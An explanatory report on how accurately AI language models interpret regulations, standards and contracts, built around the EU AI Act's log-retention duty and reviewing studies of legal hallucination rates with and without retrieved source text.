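# How Reliably AI Models Read and Apply Regulations and Technical Standards Placed in Front of Them

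## What compliance work asks of a model, and what counts as a misreading

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers train it to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Compliance staff, lawyers and engineers now give these models a regulation, technical standard or contract and ask them to identify what it requires, assess whether a particular case meets it, or write a document that cites it.

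A model can get the wording of a rule from its training or from text in its input. Training leaves traces of many laws in the model's numerical settings, but not a copy it can look up. When a question comes with no source text, called a closed-book question, the model answers from those traces, and its wording of a clause may be exact, roughly right or invented. Supplied text is regulation, standard or contract wording placed in the model's input with the question, whether as a pasted paragraph, an attached file or a passage fetched by other software. The traces from training remain available to the model when it answers from supplied text, even where the two disagree.

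Often the source is too long to supply whole, or there are hundreds of documents and nobody knows which one matters. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches the material first. Software splits it into passages and gives the model the few that best match the question, and the model answers from those. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested assistants on the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and included a plain version of RAG for comparison, in which the model answered from five excerpts. A definition that ranked sixth among the matches would not reach the model. More elaborate assistants search, check the results and search again.

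### Four tasks

The simplest task is looking up a clause, such as the AI Act's definition of "risk". Article 3(2) defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and a reader can check this in a minute.

Listing obligations means finding every duty that falls on, say, a hospital or an employer, wherever it appears in the text. The result is harder to check because the typical error is an omission, and a list missing two duties looks as complete as the full one.

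Judging a case means applying the text to the facts and deciding whether the case complies. One test question by Virgolin and colleagues concerns a private contractor that runs a region's gas supply for the local government. The contractor licenses an AI system from a vendor, adjusts it on local data and puts it into service under its own brand. A model must identify the provisions that determine the contractor's legal position and decide whether the contractor has to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. The expected answer draws on five articles and an annex. Whether the assessment is required depends on an exclusion in Article 27, which exempts systems for critical infrastructure.

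Compliance work also includes drafting policies, technical files and letters to regulators, with a citation for each claim. Any error from the other tasks can recur in a draft, where the citation makes it look as if someone had checked it. Virgolin and colleagues treat traceability as a condition of use in this field, since a claim that the user cannot verify against the law is not reliable.

### The parts of a provision

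Legal sentences are dense, and Article 26(6) of the AI Act is a typical example. It requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to keep the logs (records a system generates automatically as it runs) that are under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The full wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 26*, is a single sentence of about sixty words, with a short addition for financial institutions. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this article. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a third-party copy of the consolidated text (the Act with its amendments worked in), has the same wording.

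Suppose an employer uses software that ranks job applicants, and asks a model what to do about the logs.

A model first has to identify whom a duty applies to. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the definition of a deployer as a person or organisation using an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The employer fits that definition. The company that developed and sells the software is the provider, which has its own log duty under Articles 16 and 19. An answer that overlooks this distinction may assign the logs to the vendor alone. Under Article 25, a deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market also counts as a provider and takes on the provider's duties.

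"High-risk" is the part most likely to mislead, because it looks like ordinary English. It has a local definition, a special meaning that the document gives to a familiar word, and the definition is not in Article 3 with the others. The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways for a system to qualify. It may be a safety component of a product that listed EU product law covers, or be such a product itself, where that law also requires an outside body to assess the product. Or it may fall under Annex III, whose eight areas the law firm Arthur Cox lists:

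- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- access to essential services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Software that ranks job applicants falls under the employment category in Annex III. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but the exemption doesn't apply to any system that profiles people. In an exception chain like this one, A holds unless B applies, and C overrides B. Ranking applicants on their personal data is very probably profiling, so the employer's tool stays high-risk. A model that stopped reading at the exemption could wrongly conclude that it isn't. The Commission's draft guidelines on the term "high-risk" run to 167 pages, according to the law firm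 Hogan Lovells.

The verb "shall" makes keeping the logs a duty. With "may", the employer could decide whether to keep them. Drafters choose between these words deliberately. In the amended Article 57, member states "shall" ensure that at least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised setting for testing AI systems) exists at national level, while the EU's AI Office "may" establish one at Union level. International technical standards commonly follow a similar convention, with "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a permission. In everyday prose the three words are close in meaning, so a summary that swaps them still reads naturally.

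Six months is a minimum, and the period must also suit the system's intended purpose. For a hiring tool, that could well mean longer, because a rejected applicant might complain late. An employer told only "six months" may set automatic deletion at exactly that point, while one told only "a suitable period" might settle on thirty days.

The "unless" clause makes the retention period subject to other EU and national law, particularly data-protection law, and its wording allows a shorter period as well as a longer one. So nobody can give the employer a final retention period from Article 26(6) alone. The best answer from that text is at least six months, subject to other laws that someone still has to read. An answer that omits the clause makes the six-month minimum look unconditional and gives no hint that other laws need checking.

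The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, a smaller qualification that is just as easy to omit. If the vendor holds all the logs and the employer has no control over them, this paragraph does not require the employer to keep any.

### Faithful answers and correct answers

An answer is faithful if the supplied text supports every claim in it. People often confuse this with being correct under the full source, which requires the answer to agree with the whole document, including definitions and exceptions that the model may never have received.

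*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a distribution agreement that uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names listed in its Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Read by itself, that clause suggests the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that is not on the list, and this reading fits the supplied text. Under the contract as a whole, the distributor does not have to report it. Nothing in the reporting clause signals that the word is narrower than usual, because its author was writing for someone who had already read the definitions.

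The log rule produces the same gap. In December 2026 the employer asks whether it must keep its logs now, and the system supplies only Article 26(6). "Yes, for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise" follows the paragraph closely, since a duty stated without a date reads as a duty in force, although a strict grader might object that the paragraph does not contain the word "now". But the answer is wrong, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, changed the start dates in Article 113. Article 26 applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk through product law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, has the same two dates.

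Even after December 2027, the answer could be no. Article 111(2) generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the start date, until their design changes significantly. Public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. An employer with an old, unaltered tool would therefore also need to read Article 111, which is 85 articles away from the log duty.

An answer can also be correct without being supported by the supplied text. For example, a model given only Article 26(6) might add from training that the duty starts on 2 December 2027. The date is right, but a colleague who follows the citation will not find it there. A model whose training ended before July 2026 could do the same with the old date, 2 August 2026, and its answer would look just as well founded to a reader.

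The term "hallucination" therefore needs care. Broadly, it means any claim that the source does not support, but some studies define it more narrowly or more widely than others, and whether a claim counts also depends on which source it is checked against. Wu and Xiao sort errors by the standard that applies: knowledge of the world, the supplied input, or the full document. The Trademarks answer passes a check against the supplied clause but fails one against the whole contract.

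The supplied text may itself be faulty. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* is labelled "verbatim", but its copy of Article 113 breaks off after "shall apply from:", where the two high-risk dates should be. The general date of 2 August 2026 appears a few lines earlier, and a model using this copy could easily use that date instead.

### Kinds of misreading

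Some of the errors described below already appear on published web pages. In the consultancy INNOQ's online browser for the AI Act, the text of *Article 26* under the heading "Legal Text" omits the requirement that the log retention period suit the system's purpose. It also allows other law, or the instructions for use, only to lengthen the six months, a limit that is not in the official wording. The website Agent Liability EU describes the log duty in outline but places it in Article 26(5), which deals with monitoring and incidents. A web search can bring either page into a model's input, whether a person or a model wrote it.

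| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | The reference points to something that does not exist | An answer cites Article 26(14); the article ends at paragraph 12 |
| Wrong clause number | The rule exists, but in another place | Agent Liability EU puts the log duty in Article 26(5) instead of 26(6) |
| Misquotation | Words presented as the source's differ from the source | INNOQ's "Legal Text" allows other law only to lengthen the period |
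| Misrepresentation | The cited clause is real but does not contain the claim | An answer cites Article 26(6) for a duty to send logs to a regulator twice a year |
| Missed definition | The everyday meaning replaces the document's own | An answer treats a tool as "high-risk" because the firm's internal register rates it so |
| Missed exception | The general rule appears where an exception decides the case | An answer gives six months to a firm whose national law sets a different period |
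| Outdated version | The text was once right and has since changed | An answer starts the log duty for hiring tools on 2 August 2026 |

A reader who opens the cited clause and finds no support for the claim can't tell from that clause alone whether the clause number is wrong or the claim misrepresents the document. If the rule appears elsewhere in the document, correcting the number fixes the sentence, but otherwise the sentence has to be deleted. The categories also overlap. INNOQ's misquotation would cause a reader to miss an exception whenever another law shortened the period.

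Fabricated citations get most of the attention, but they are probably the easiest of the seven to catch, because the lookup fails. A missed definition is harder to catch because the cited source exists and the quotation matches it word for word, even though the conclusion is wrong. Missed exceptions are harder to catch for the same reason, as are outdated versions if the checker opens the same old copy.

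### Why a small slip matters

Near-synonyms are harmless in most writing, but in compliance work they can misstate a requirement. If a company must keep its logs but the operations team is told that it "should", the team may reasonably take that as advice and stop keeping them when storage gets expensive.

Legislators can change an obligation by changing a few words. Article 4 of the AI Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure the AI literacy of their staff. Since the European Union's July amendment, they must instead take measures to support its development, and the new text specifies that they need not guarantee any individual's level. A training policy based on the old wording would commit a company to more than the law now requires, while a summary saying the law only encourages such measures would omit a duty that still exists.

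Even careful institutions get dates wrong. The European Parliament's timeline says that Parliament and Council adopted the amendment on 29 May 2026, but the regulation itself is dated 8 July. Such an error does little harm in a background briefing. In a start date or a reply to an authority, an error of that size can be expensive, and responsibility falls on the organisation that sent the document and often on the person who signed it. Under the amended Act, companies supervised by the AI Office can be fined for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to the Office's requests, with no exception for replies drafted by a model.

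## Memory or supplied text: what the hallucination studies measured

Attaching the regulation to a compliance question is better than relying on what the model remembers, but published hallucination rates support this less directly than people often assume. Most of the rates come from US case law, where researchers can easily check whether a cited case exists, and each research group counted something different. For example, a rate of 58% may refer to whole answers, and a rate of 1.5% to single statements inside long ones.

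### Asking from memory

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models (ChatGPT 4, ChatGPT 3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2) more than 800,000 closed-book questions about US federal court cases. They randomly sampled 5,000 cases from each of three levels of court. The questions covered fourteen tasks, ranging from whether a case exists to what legal principle it stands for. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it conflicted with the facts of the world, but did not count refusals to answer.

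Nine of the tasks had answers recorded in legal databases, and on these the error rate ranged from 58% for ChatGPT 4 to 88% for Llama 2. For the other five, the researchers asked the model each question twice, with some randomness in its choice of words, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. A contradiction means at least one answer is false, but this method misses errors when both answers are false and consistent. An earlier abstract of *Large Legal Fictions* starts the headline range of error rates at 69%, for ChatGPT 3.5, while *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, gives it as 58% to 82%.

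These are old models, and the pattern of their errors is more useful now than their error rates. They did best at confirming that a case exists, partly because they tended to answer "yes" about any case, including invented ones. They did little better than chance when asked whether two Supreme Court decisions agreed. They did better on newer and better-known cases than on obscure ones. Most cases in a random sample of court decisions are obscure, so the error rates probably overstate the risk for a famous text such as the EU's data-protection regulation, the GDPR. They may be a fairer guide for a local ordinance or a specialised technical standard.

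Drafting is a different test because the model chooses which sources to mention. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) collected court filings that contained AI-generated hallucinations and worked backwards to prompts that could have produced them. They gave the same 92 prompts to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The sample prompts they published set out the facts of a dispute and ask for relevant cases, but contain no case law. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers checked all of them against two legal databases.

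The early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release, in mid-2024, and rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, in November 2025. The rise is statistically significant (p = 0.001).

Liu and colleagues counted a citation as hallucinated only if the case did not exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. One draft, for example, cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but that reference belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A real, correctly named case cited for something it never decided would not count, so the rates are a minimum and exclude misrepresentation.

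Even so, bad citations add up over a document. Eight models each answered 92 prompts, producing 736 documents with roughly eleven citations each. At GPT-5.1's error rate, that is about seven bad citations in every ten documents. The true figure is probably higher, since newer models cite more cases per document than older ones. They also cite less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did, which makes checking slower. However, obscure cases do not explain the rise in error rates after 2024, because the GPT-4o models drew on the least-cited cases of all and still had the lowest error rates.

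*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) reports numbers that look far worse. It tested 21 models closed-book on about 24,000 items built from 1,000 US court opinions. In the main task, a model reads a lawyer's question based on one of the opinions and must name the cases the judge cited. One question concerns a passenger in a car that New Jersey police searched without a warrant, and the reference answer lists more than a dozen decisions. The score combines the share of the model's citations that are on the list with the share of the list that the model found. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, with 6.80 out of 100.

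That doesn't mean 93% of its citations were invented, because a real and relevant case counts as wrong if this particular judge didn't cite it. The researchers also generally capped answers at 400 tokens, roughly 300 words, which left little room for a long list. An experienced lawyer working from memory would probably score poorly too. Chen and colleagues warn against treating the judges' lists as the only acceptable answers.

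Their second headline figure, the "misleading answer rate", is even easier to misread. It covers only answers that scored 40 or less, and it measures how often the model named a specific case in those answers when it could have declined to answer. The rate was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models and 89% for GPT-5-mini, so the models rarely admitted that they didn't know. Some of the "misleading" answers may have named valid cases that weren't on the list.

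Chen and colleagues also tested an instruction not to guess when uncertain on three small open models. The rate of misleading answers fell from 100% to 62.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 89.8% to 69.9% for Qwen3-14B, but only to 98.3% for Mistral-7B. The share of correct citations stayed near zero for all three. Such an instruction can make a model decline more often, but it can't supply a reference that the model doesn't have.

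Their finding that models are better at checking a citation than at producing one needs a caveat. The scores for spotting a wrong volume or page number, between 41 and 76, seem to support it. But a model that reports an error in every paragraph and never finds the right correction would score 40 out of 100, because the marking scheme gives it two points out of five for each paragraph. Sixteen of the 21 models scored below 48.

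*Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Hong Kong's Code of Practice for Fire Safety in Buildings 2011, using 400 multiple-choice and 100 open questions. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and two architects and a fire engineer checked them. The prompts named the code but included none of its text, so this was a closed-book test. Grok-4, which had the top score, may be an exception, since the researchers suggest that it searched the web.

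On multiple-choice questions, the commercial models got between 79.5% and 90% right, and the open models between 66% and 79%. Twelve of the fourteen set-ups did worse when the prompt didn't mention Hong Kong, which suggests that naming the place helps when asking about a building code.

The open questions were harder. One describes a restaurant with about 80 patrons whose main exit door swings inward, and asks whether this is acceptable and what has to change. It isn't acceptable, because a door that serves more than 30 people has to open in the direction of escape. Architects and fire engineers rated the answers of five set-ups, and the average accuracy marks fell between 57 and 66 out of 100. Claude Opus, which scored 86% on multiple choice, got 66. The marks reflect how serious the errors in an answer were, not the percentage of answers that were right. The raters gave 80 for citing an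 irrelevant clause, 60 for leaving out critical information, 30 for fabricated content and 0 for a basic misunderstanding. Qiu and colleagues report that most answers had major issues of this kind.

The marks also exclude 32 of the 100 questions because the experts disagreed too much on them. Every set-up scored higher for clarity than for accuracy, so good writing did not indicate a correct answer. Compliance questions rarely come with four options, so the results on the open questions are the better guide to closed-book use.

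### Supplying the text through a search system

Companies sold RAG as the solution to this problem. In February 2024 an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said that RAG in Westlaw's new assistant "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Its rival LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". Magesh and colleagues tested those claims between March and May 2024. They put 202 publicly preregistered questions to LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products and, for comparison, GPT-4 working closed-book, and marked every answer by hand.

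Their definition is wider than the one Dahl and colleagues used. An answer counts as hallucinated if it contains a false statement or cites a source for a claim the source does not support. Refusals and correct answers without a citation count as incomplete.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | about 42% | 25% | 33% |
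| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | just over 1 in 6 |

LexisNexis's claim was true only in that the links led to real documents. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it offered a real case that another judge had decided. Westlaw's assistant attributed a rule about loan collateral to the Supreme Court, which had held the opposite. A user who checked only that the cited case existed would have missed both errors.

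All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did from memory, which is the most direct evidence here for supplying text. But part of the improvement came from not answering. When incomplete answers are excluded, hallucinations made up about a fifth of the remaining answers for Lexis+ AI, more than two-fifths for Westlaw and nearly half for Practical Law. By that measure, Magesh and colleagues found neither of the Thomson Reuters products significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4, which they had told not to hedge. Westlaw's answers also had more room for mistakes because they were longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI.

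Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, separate the length of an answer from its accuracy. They analysed eight systems, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four models. The search methods were BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and E5, which compares meanings. The models were Llama3-8B, Mixtral-8x7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5. The systems answered 149 questions in English on the GDPR and 168 in French on Luxembourg's civil code. Experts had validated a reference answer for each question.

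The analysis breaks each answer into claims, the smallest statements that someone can check separately. A claim counts as hallucinated if the evidence contradicts it or doesn't support it. The claim-level rate is the share of claims that are hallucinated, and the answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim.

| Search method and model | GDPR: claims per answer | GDPR: claim-level rate | GDPR: answer-level rate | Civil code: claims per answer | Civil code: claim-level rate | Civil code: answer-level rate |
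|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, Llama3-8B | 10.6 | 4.6% | 29.5% | 6.1 | 17.9% | 45.8% |
| BM25, Mixtral-8x7B | 10.1 | 3.4% | 20.1% | 6.4 | 16.4% | 41.1% |
| BM25, GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 6.9 | 4.1% | 15.5% |
| BM25, GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 7.5 | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| E5, Llama3-8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 5.7 | 11.2% | 32.1% |
| E5, Mixtral-8x7B | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% | 4.0 | 4.7% | 13.7% |
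| E5, GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 4.3 | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| E5, GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 6.2 | 4.9% | 22.0% |

On the GDPR, GPT-5 with BM25 had a claim-level error rate of 1.5%, but its average answer made 17.9 claims. If errors occurred independently, the chance that all 17.9 claims were sound would be 0.985 to the power of 17.9, or about 76%, so roughly 24% of answers would contain an error. The observed figure was 20.1%, or 30 answers out of 149.

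The observed figure is lower because errors cluster in fewer answers than they would if they were independent. Half of those 30 answers had two or more bad claims, and one had five. The gap is probably larger than it looks, because the 1.5% appears to be an average of each answer's error rate, which gives short answers as much weight as long ones. Counting the bad claims directly gives 51 out of about 2,670, or 1.9%, and at that rate independent errors would appear in 29% of answers. Some of the clustering may reflect length, since the number of claims per answer varied a great deal.

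GPT-4 shows the effect of length even more clearly. Its claim-level error rate on the GDPR was almost the same with either search method, at 2.9% and 3.0%. But it made nearly twice as many claims per answer with BM25 as with E5, and 30.9% of its BM25 answers contained an error, compared with 20.1% of its E5 answers. The answer-level rate is more useful to someone who has to sign the whole document, while the claim-level rate is a better guide to how many corrections to expect. Asking for a shorter answer may well reduce the number of errors, but it also makes an omission more likely.

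The better search method depended on the model. Changing from BM25 to E5 raised GPT-5's answer-level rate on the civil code from 8.3% to 22.0%, but cut Mixtral's from 41.1% to 13.7%. A company that replaces one part of such a system can't assume its old test results still hold.

A contradicted claim is more serious than an unsupported one because it conflicts with the evidence, while an unsupported claim may be true, like the start date in the earlier example that a model adds correctly from training. Das and colleagues also give strict rates, which count only contradictions. For GPT-5 with E5 on the GDPR, 36.2% of answers contained a hallucinated claim of either kind, but only 5.3% contained a contradicted one. Most of its errors were unsupported additions. In a compliance document, somebody still has to find a source for each one or delete it.

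The strict rates for the civil code are unusable because some are higher than the overall rates. This should be impossible, since contradicted claims are a subset of hallucinated claims. GPT-5 with BM25, for example, has a strict answer-level rate of 16.6% on the civil code and an overall rate of 8.3%. Several other systems have the same problem, and the paper doesn't explain it. The GDPR figures have only one such case, with a small gap between the strict rate (20.8%) and the overall rate (20.1%).

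To test whether the results would carry over, Das and colleagues had a legal expert write 142 new questions and ran six of the systems on them. The broad contrast between the GPT models and Llama held, which supports their conclusion that the main trends did, but GPT-5 with BM25 lost its lead. Its answer-level rate was 22.5% on the GDPR and 33.8% on the civil code, where it tied with one of the Llama systems. GPT-4 with E5 did much better, at 4.2% and 8.5%. Because the ranking changed this much with new questions, it is a poor basis for choosing a product.

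### Questions with a false premise

Some questions contain a mistake that a good answer has to correct. Das and colleagues give the example of a user asking how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments and safeguards to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many of the systems accepted the premise and described a nonexistent procedure. Compliance staff often ask questions like this in good faith, for instance when they half remember a rule or confuse it with a similar one from another country.

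The original question set had only 13 false-premise questions, and GPT-5 with BM25 hallucinated on none of them. The expert's set had 26 false-premise questions on the GDPR and, judging by the percentages, 31 on the civil code, so its results are more informative.

| Search method and model | False-premise questions, GDPR | False-premise questions, civil code |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, Llama3-8B | 53.9% | 41.9% |
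| BM25, GPT-4 | 23.1% | 9.7% |
| BM25, GPT-5 | 30.8% | 32.3% |
| E5, Llama3-8B | 30.8% | 54.8% |
| E5, GPT-4 | 11.5% | 6.5% |
| E5, GPT-5 | 23.1% | 38.7% |

These are answer-level rates. On the GDPR, all six systems did worse on false-premise questions than on any other kind. On the civil code, the pattern was weaker, and both GPT-4 systems did slightly better on false-premise questions than on general research questions.

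The rates may overstate how often a system accepted the false premise. They count any hallucinated claim, even in an answer that rejected the premise and then added something unsupported. The correct reply to the registry question is that the GDPR contains no such duty, but a strict check could mark even that as unsupported, because a few retrieved passages can hardly prove that something is absent from a regulation.

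Magesh and colleagues found the opposite. The legal research products they tested were most accurate on false-premise questions, of which there were 22. The choice of questions may explain part of the difference. One of theirs asks for a case in which a pedestrian committed theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels. That premise is obviously absurd, whereas a public registry sounds like something the GDPR might require. If plausible mistakes are harder to catch, the results from Das and colleagues are closer to everyday compliance work. Users can also easily ask "Does the GDPR require this?" before asking how to do it.

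### Comparing the rates, and using them now

The studies measured errors differently, so their error rates can't show whether a model is safer with or without the text. GPT-5.1 got 6.57% of its citations wrong from memory, while the best system on the GDPR had an error in 20.1% of its answers when given the text. The first figure is a share of citations and the second is a share of answers. Liu and colleagues also counted only cases that didn't exist or had the wrong name, while Das and colleagues counted every unsupported statement.

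| Study | Source text | What counts as an error | What the figure is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl and colleagues | None | An answer that conflicts with the facts | Questions |
| Liu and colleagues | None | A case that doesn't exist or has the wrong name | Citations |
| Chen and colleagues | None | Naming a case when the model could have declined | Low-scoring answers only |
| Qiu and colleagues | None | Omissions, inventions and misreadings | Nothing: it is an average mark |
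| Magesh and colleagues | Retrieved | A false statement, or a citation that doesn't support the claim | Questions |
| Das and colleagues | Retrieved | A claim that the evidence doesn't support | Claims, or answers |

None of the six groups ran the same model on the same questions with and without the text, the experiment that would settle the matter. Magesh and colleagues came closest by comparing GPT-4 with Westlaw's assistant, which appears to run on GPT-4, but the assistant adds much more to the model than retrieved passages.

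The figures are also ageing. The newest ChatGPT model in these studies is GPT-5.1, from November 2025, and Das and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-5. Models have become much more capable since, so these rates are not a reliable estimate of the error rate of a system bought at the end of 2026. But a newer model has not necessarily solved the problem. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than GPT-4o had a year earlier, and on the expert's questions GPT-5 gave more answers with a hallucinated claim than GPT-4, with both search methods and on both laws. Longer drafts also have more chances for error, whichever model writes them. If one claim in a thousand were wrong and errors were independent, a draft with 200 claims would have at least one error about 18% of the time.

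The stronger argument for supplying the text is that readers can check each claim against it, whereas with a closed-book answer they must first find the source. Neither Magesh and colleagues nor Das and colleagues tested the simplest arrangement, in which a user attaches the whole of the relevant regulation. Attaching it all removes the risk that a search misses the right passage, but only if the user has the right version and includes everything it refers to.

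## Assembling the text: versions, definitions and linked rules

Anyone who attaches a regulation to a question has to choose which version to use, which country's law applies and how much of the surrounding text to include. A mistake in any of these choices can lead a model to a wrong answer even if it follows the supplied text faithfully.

### The version in force

The European Union's July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, known as the AI Omnibus, shows how much a single update can change. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. It changed the start dates, the AI literacy duty and which systems are high-risk, and it moved some rules to other articles or out of the Act altogether.

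| Question | Answer from the 2024 text | Answer from the amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Can a provider use sensitive personal data to detect bias in a high-risk system? | Yes, under the conditions in Article 10(5) | Yes, but under Article 4a(1); Article 10(5) no longer exists |
| Can a deployer do the same? | The Act gives no basis for it | Yes, where strictly necessary, under Article 4a(2) |
| Is an AI feature that only adds convenience to a product a safety component? | Unclear | No, under Article 6(1a), unless its failure would endanger health and safety |
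| Do the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to AI in machinery? | Yes, from their start date | No, they will reach machinery through the EU's Machinery Regulation |

A colleague who can't find Article 10(5) in the current text may conclude that the model invented it, when the citation only needs updating to Article 4a(1).

Even a current copy of the AI Act is now the wrong document for most questions about AI in machinery. The European Commission has to add requirements matching those in the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. The final text will not exist until the Commission adopts them.

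As with the log duty, a start date can also depend on when a system reached the market. AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a question-and-answer page from Slovenia's communications regulator, covers the Article 50(2) duty to mark AI-generated content. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

The Omnibus is not much use to a model on its own, because most of it is a list of edits to another law. One entry is just "paragraph 5 is deleted". The preamble is even riskier, because parts of it describe the law as it was before those edits. Recital 1 gives 2 August 2027 as the date by which all the Act's rules will apply, which was the old timetable, and recital 8 refers to the old literacy duty as the one Article 4 "currently" imposes. Both statements were accurate when the legislators wrote them, but they appear in the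 newest official document on the subject, so a search system that favours recent sources could easily pick them.

It is safer to give the model a consolidated text, check the relevant articles against the Official Journal, and leave out the preamble or label it as background. The prompt should also state the text's version and the date on which the question arises.

Test results need a date for the same reason. Virgolin and colleagues based their AI Act questions on the law as it stood on 1 May 2026, excluding the Omnibus. They ran the tests between May and mid-August, and two of the three off-the-shelf systems they included for comparison searched the web. One that searched in August could have found the amended law, answered correctly under it and lost marks.

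The text also has to come from the right country. The AI Act applies throughout the EU, but its rule on keeping logs defers to national law, so employers in Slovenia and Portugal need different additional texts. If the question doesn't name the country, the model has to guess it or ignore national law.

### Definitions that never reach the model

A current document doesn't help if the search software leaves out a passage the model needs. Wu and Xiao tested search set-ups that gave the model eight passages per question from commercial contracts. Only 29% to 44% of the retrieved sets contained the relevant definition. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra gave the wrong answer to the "Trademarks" question described earlier when it had only the reporting clause, but answered correctly once it had the definition.

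Wu and Xiao also invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group so that they could control which words caused the trouble. The terms were familiar words with new meanings, made-up words, or familiar words with their usual meanings. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and V4 Flash from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered the same 456 multiple-choice questions without seeing any definitions.

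| Type of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash: wrong answers | GPT-6 Astra: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar word, new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Made-up word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Familiar word, usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |
| All questions | 28.5% | 18.2% |

GPT-6 Astra was better overall, but it still got more than a third of the redefined familiar words wrong. Regulations and contracts are full of such words, including "product", "provider" and "high-risk". Made-up words caused fewer errors, perhaps because they have no familiar meaning for the model to apply by mistake.

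Following a stated definition is much easier for the strongest models than working without one. On 1,244 human-written questions that gave a term's new meaning in the prompt, GPT-6 Astra followed that meaning 99.8% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63.0%. A cheaper model may therefore need testing on this before anyone relies on it.

Asking a model to "define the key terms first" achieves very little unless it has the document's definitions to work from. On the full set of 761 invented-vocabulary questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 70% without definitions and 97% with the original ones. It scored 71% when it first wrote its own definitions from memory, which corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct ones wrong.

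Some of the gain from the original definitions may have come from matching words, since the correct option often shared vocabulary with the definition. Wu and Xiao checked 180 questions where a simple test found no such overlap. Accuracy on those questions rose from 62% to 91% with the original definition and fell to 54% with the model's own definition.

Errors on real contracts were harder to fix. GPT-5.6 Terra got 320 of 1,500 contract questions wrong. Adding the definition corrected 163 of these errors but also turned 83 correct answers into errors, so the total fell by only a quarter, to 240.

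One likely reason is that a definition can depend on text elsewhere. In one contract, "Trademarks" means the names in Exhibit A, so a question about a particular name can't be answered without that exhibit. In another, the exhibit containing the answer was redacted. Some of the questions were also faulty. Models had drafted both the questions and the answer keys. When two other models checked 20 of the contract questions, both supported the key on only 13.

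The result was much better on a separate set of 671 contract questions, where accuracy rose from 77.2% to 98.2% with the contract's own definition. With a paraphrase it rose only to 90.3%, which is a good reason to supply the original wording even when a summary would be shorter.

These results don't show how often missing definitions cause errors in ordinary work, because Wu and Xiao wrote their questions to test missing definitions. Adding definitions made almost no difference in a standard exercise where a model only has to extract clauses from contracts, probably because a model can copy out the reporting clause without knowing what "Trademarks" covers.

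### Why confidence gives little warning

Wu and Xiao tried to catch DeepSeek V4 Flash's errors by asking it how sure it was and by repeating each question to look for disagreement. The model first answered 229 of the 761 invented-vocabulary questions incorrectly. They then drew ten more answers to each question, with some randomness in the choice of words. For 93 of the 229 errors, all ten repeats gave the same wrong answer. Taking the majority answer still left 142 of the 229 errors (62%) uncorrected.

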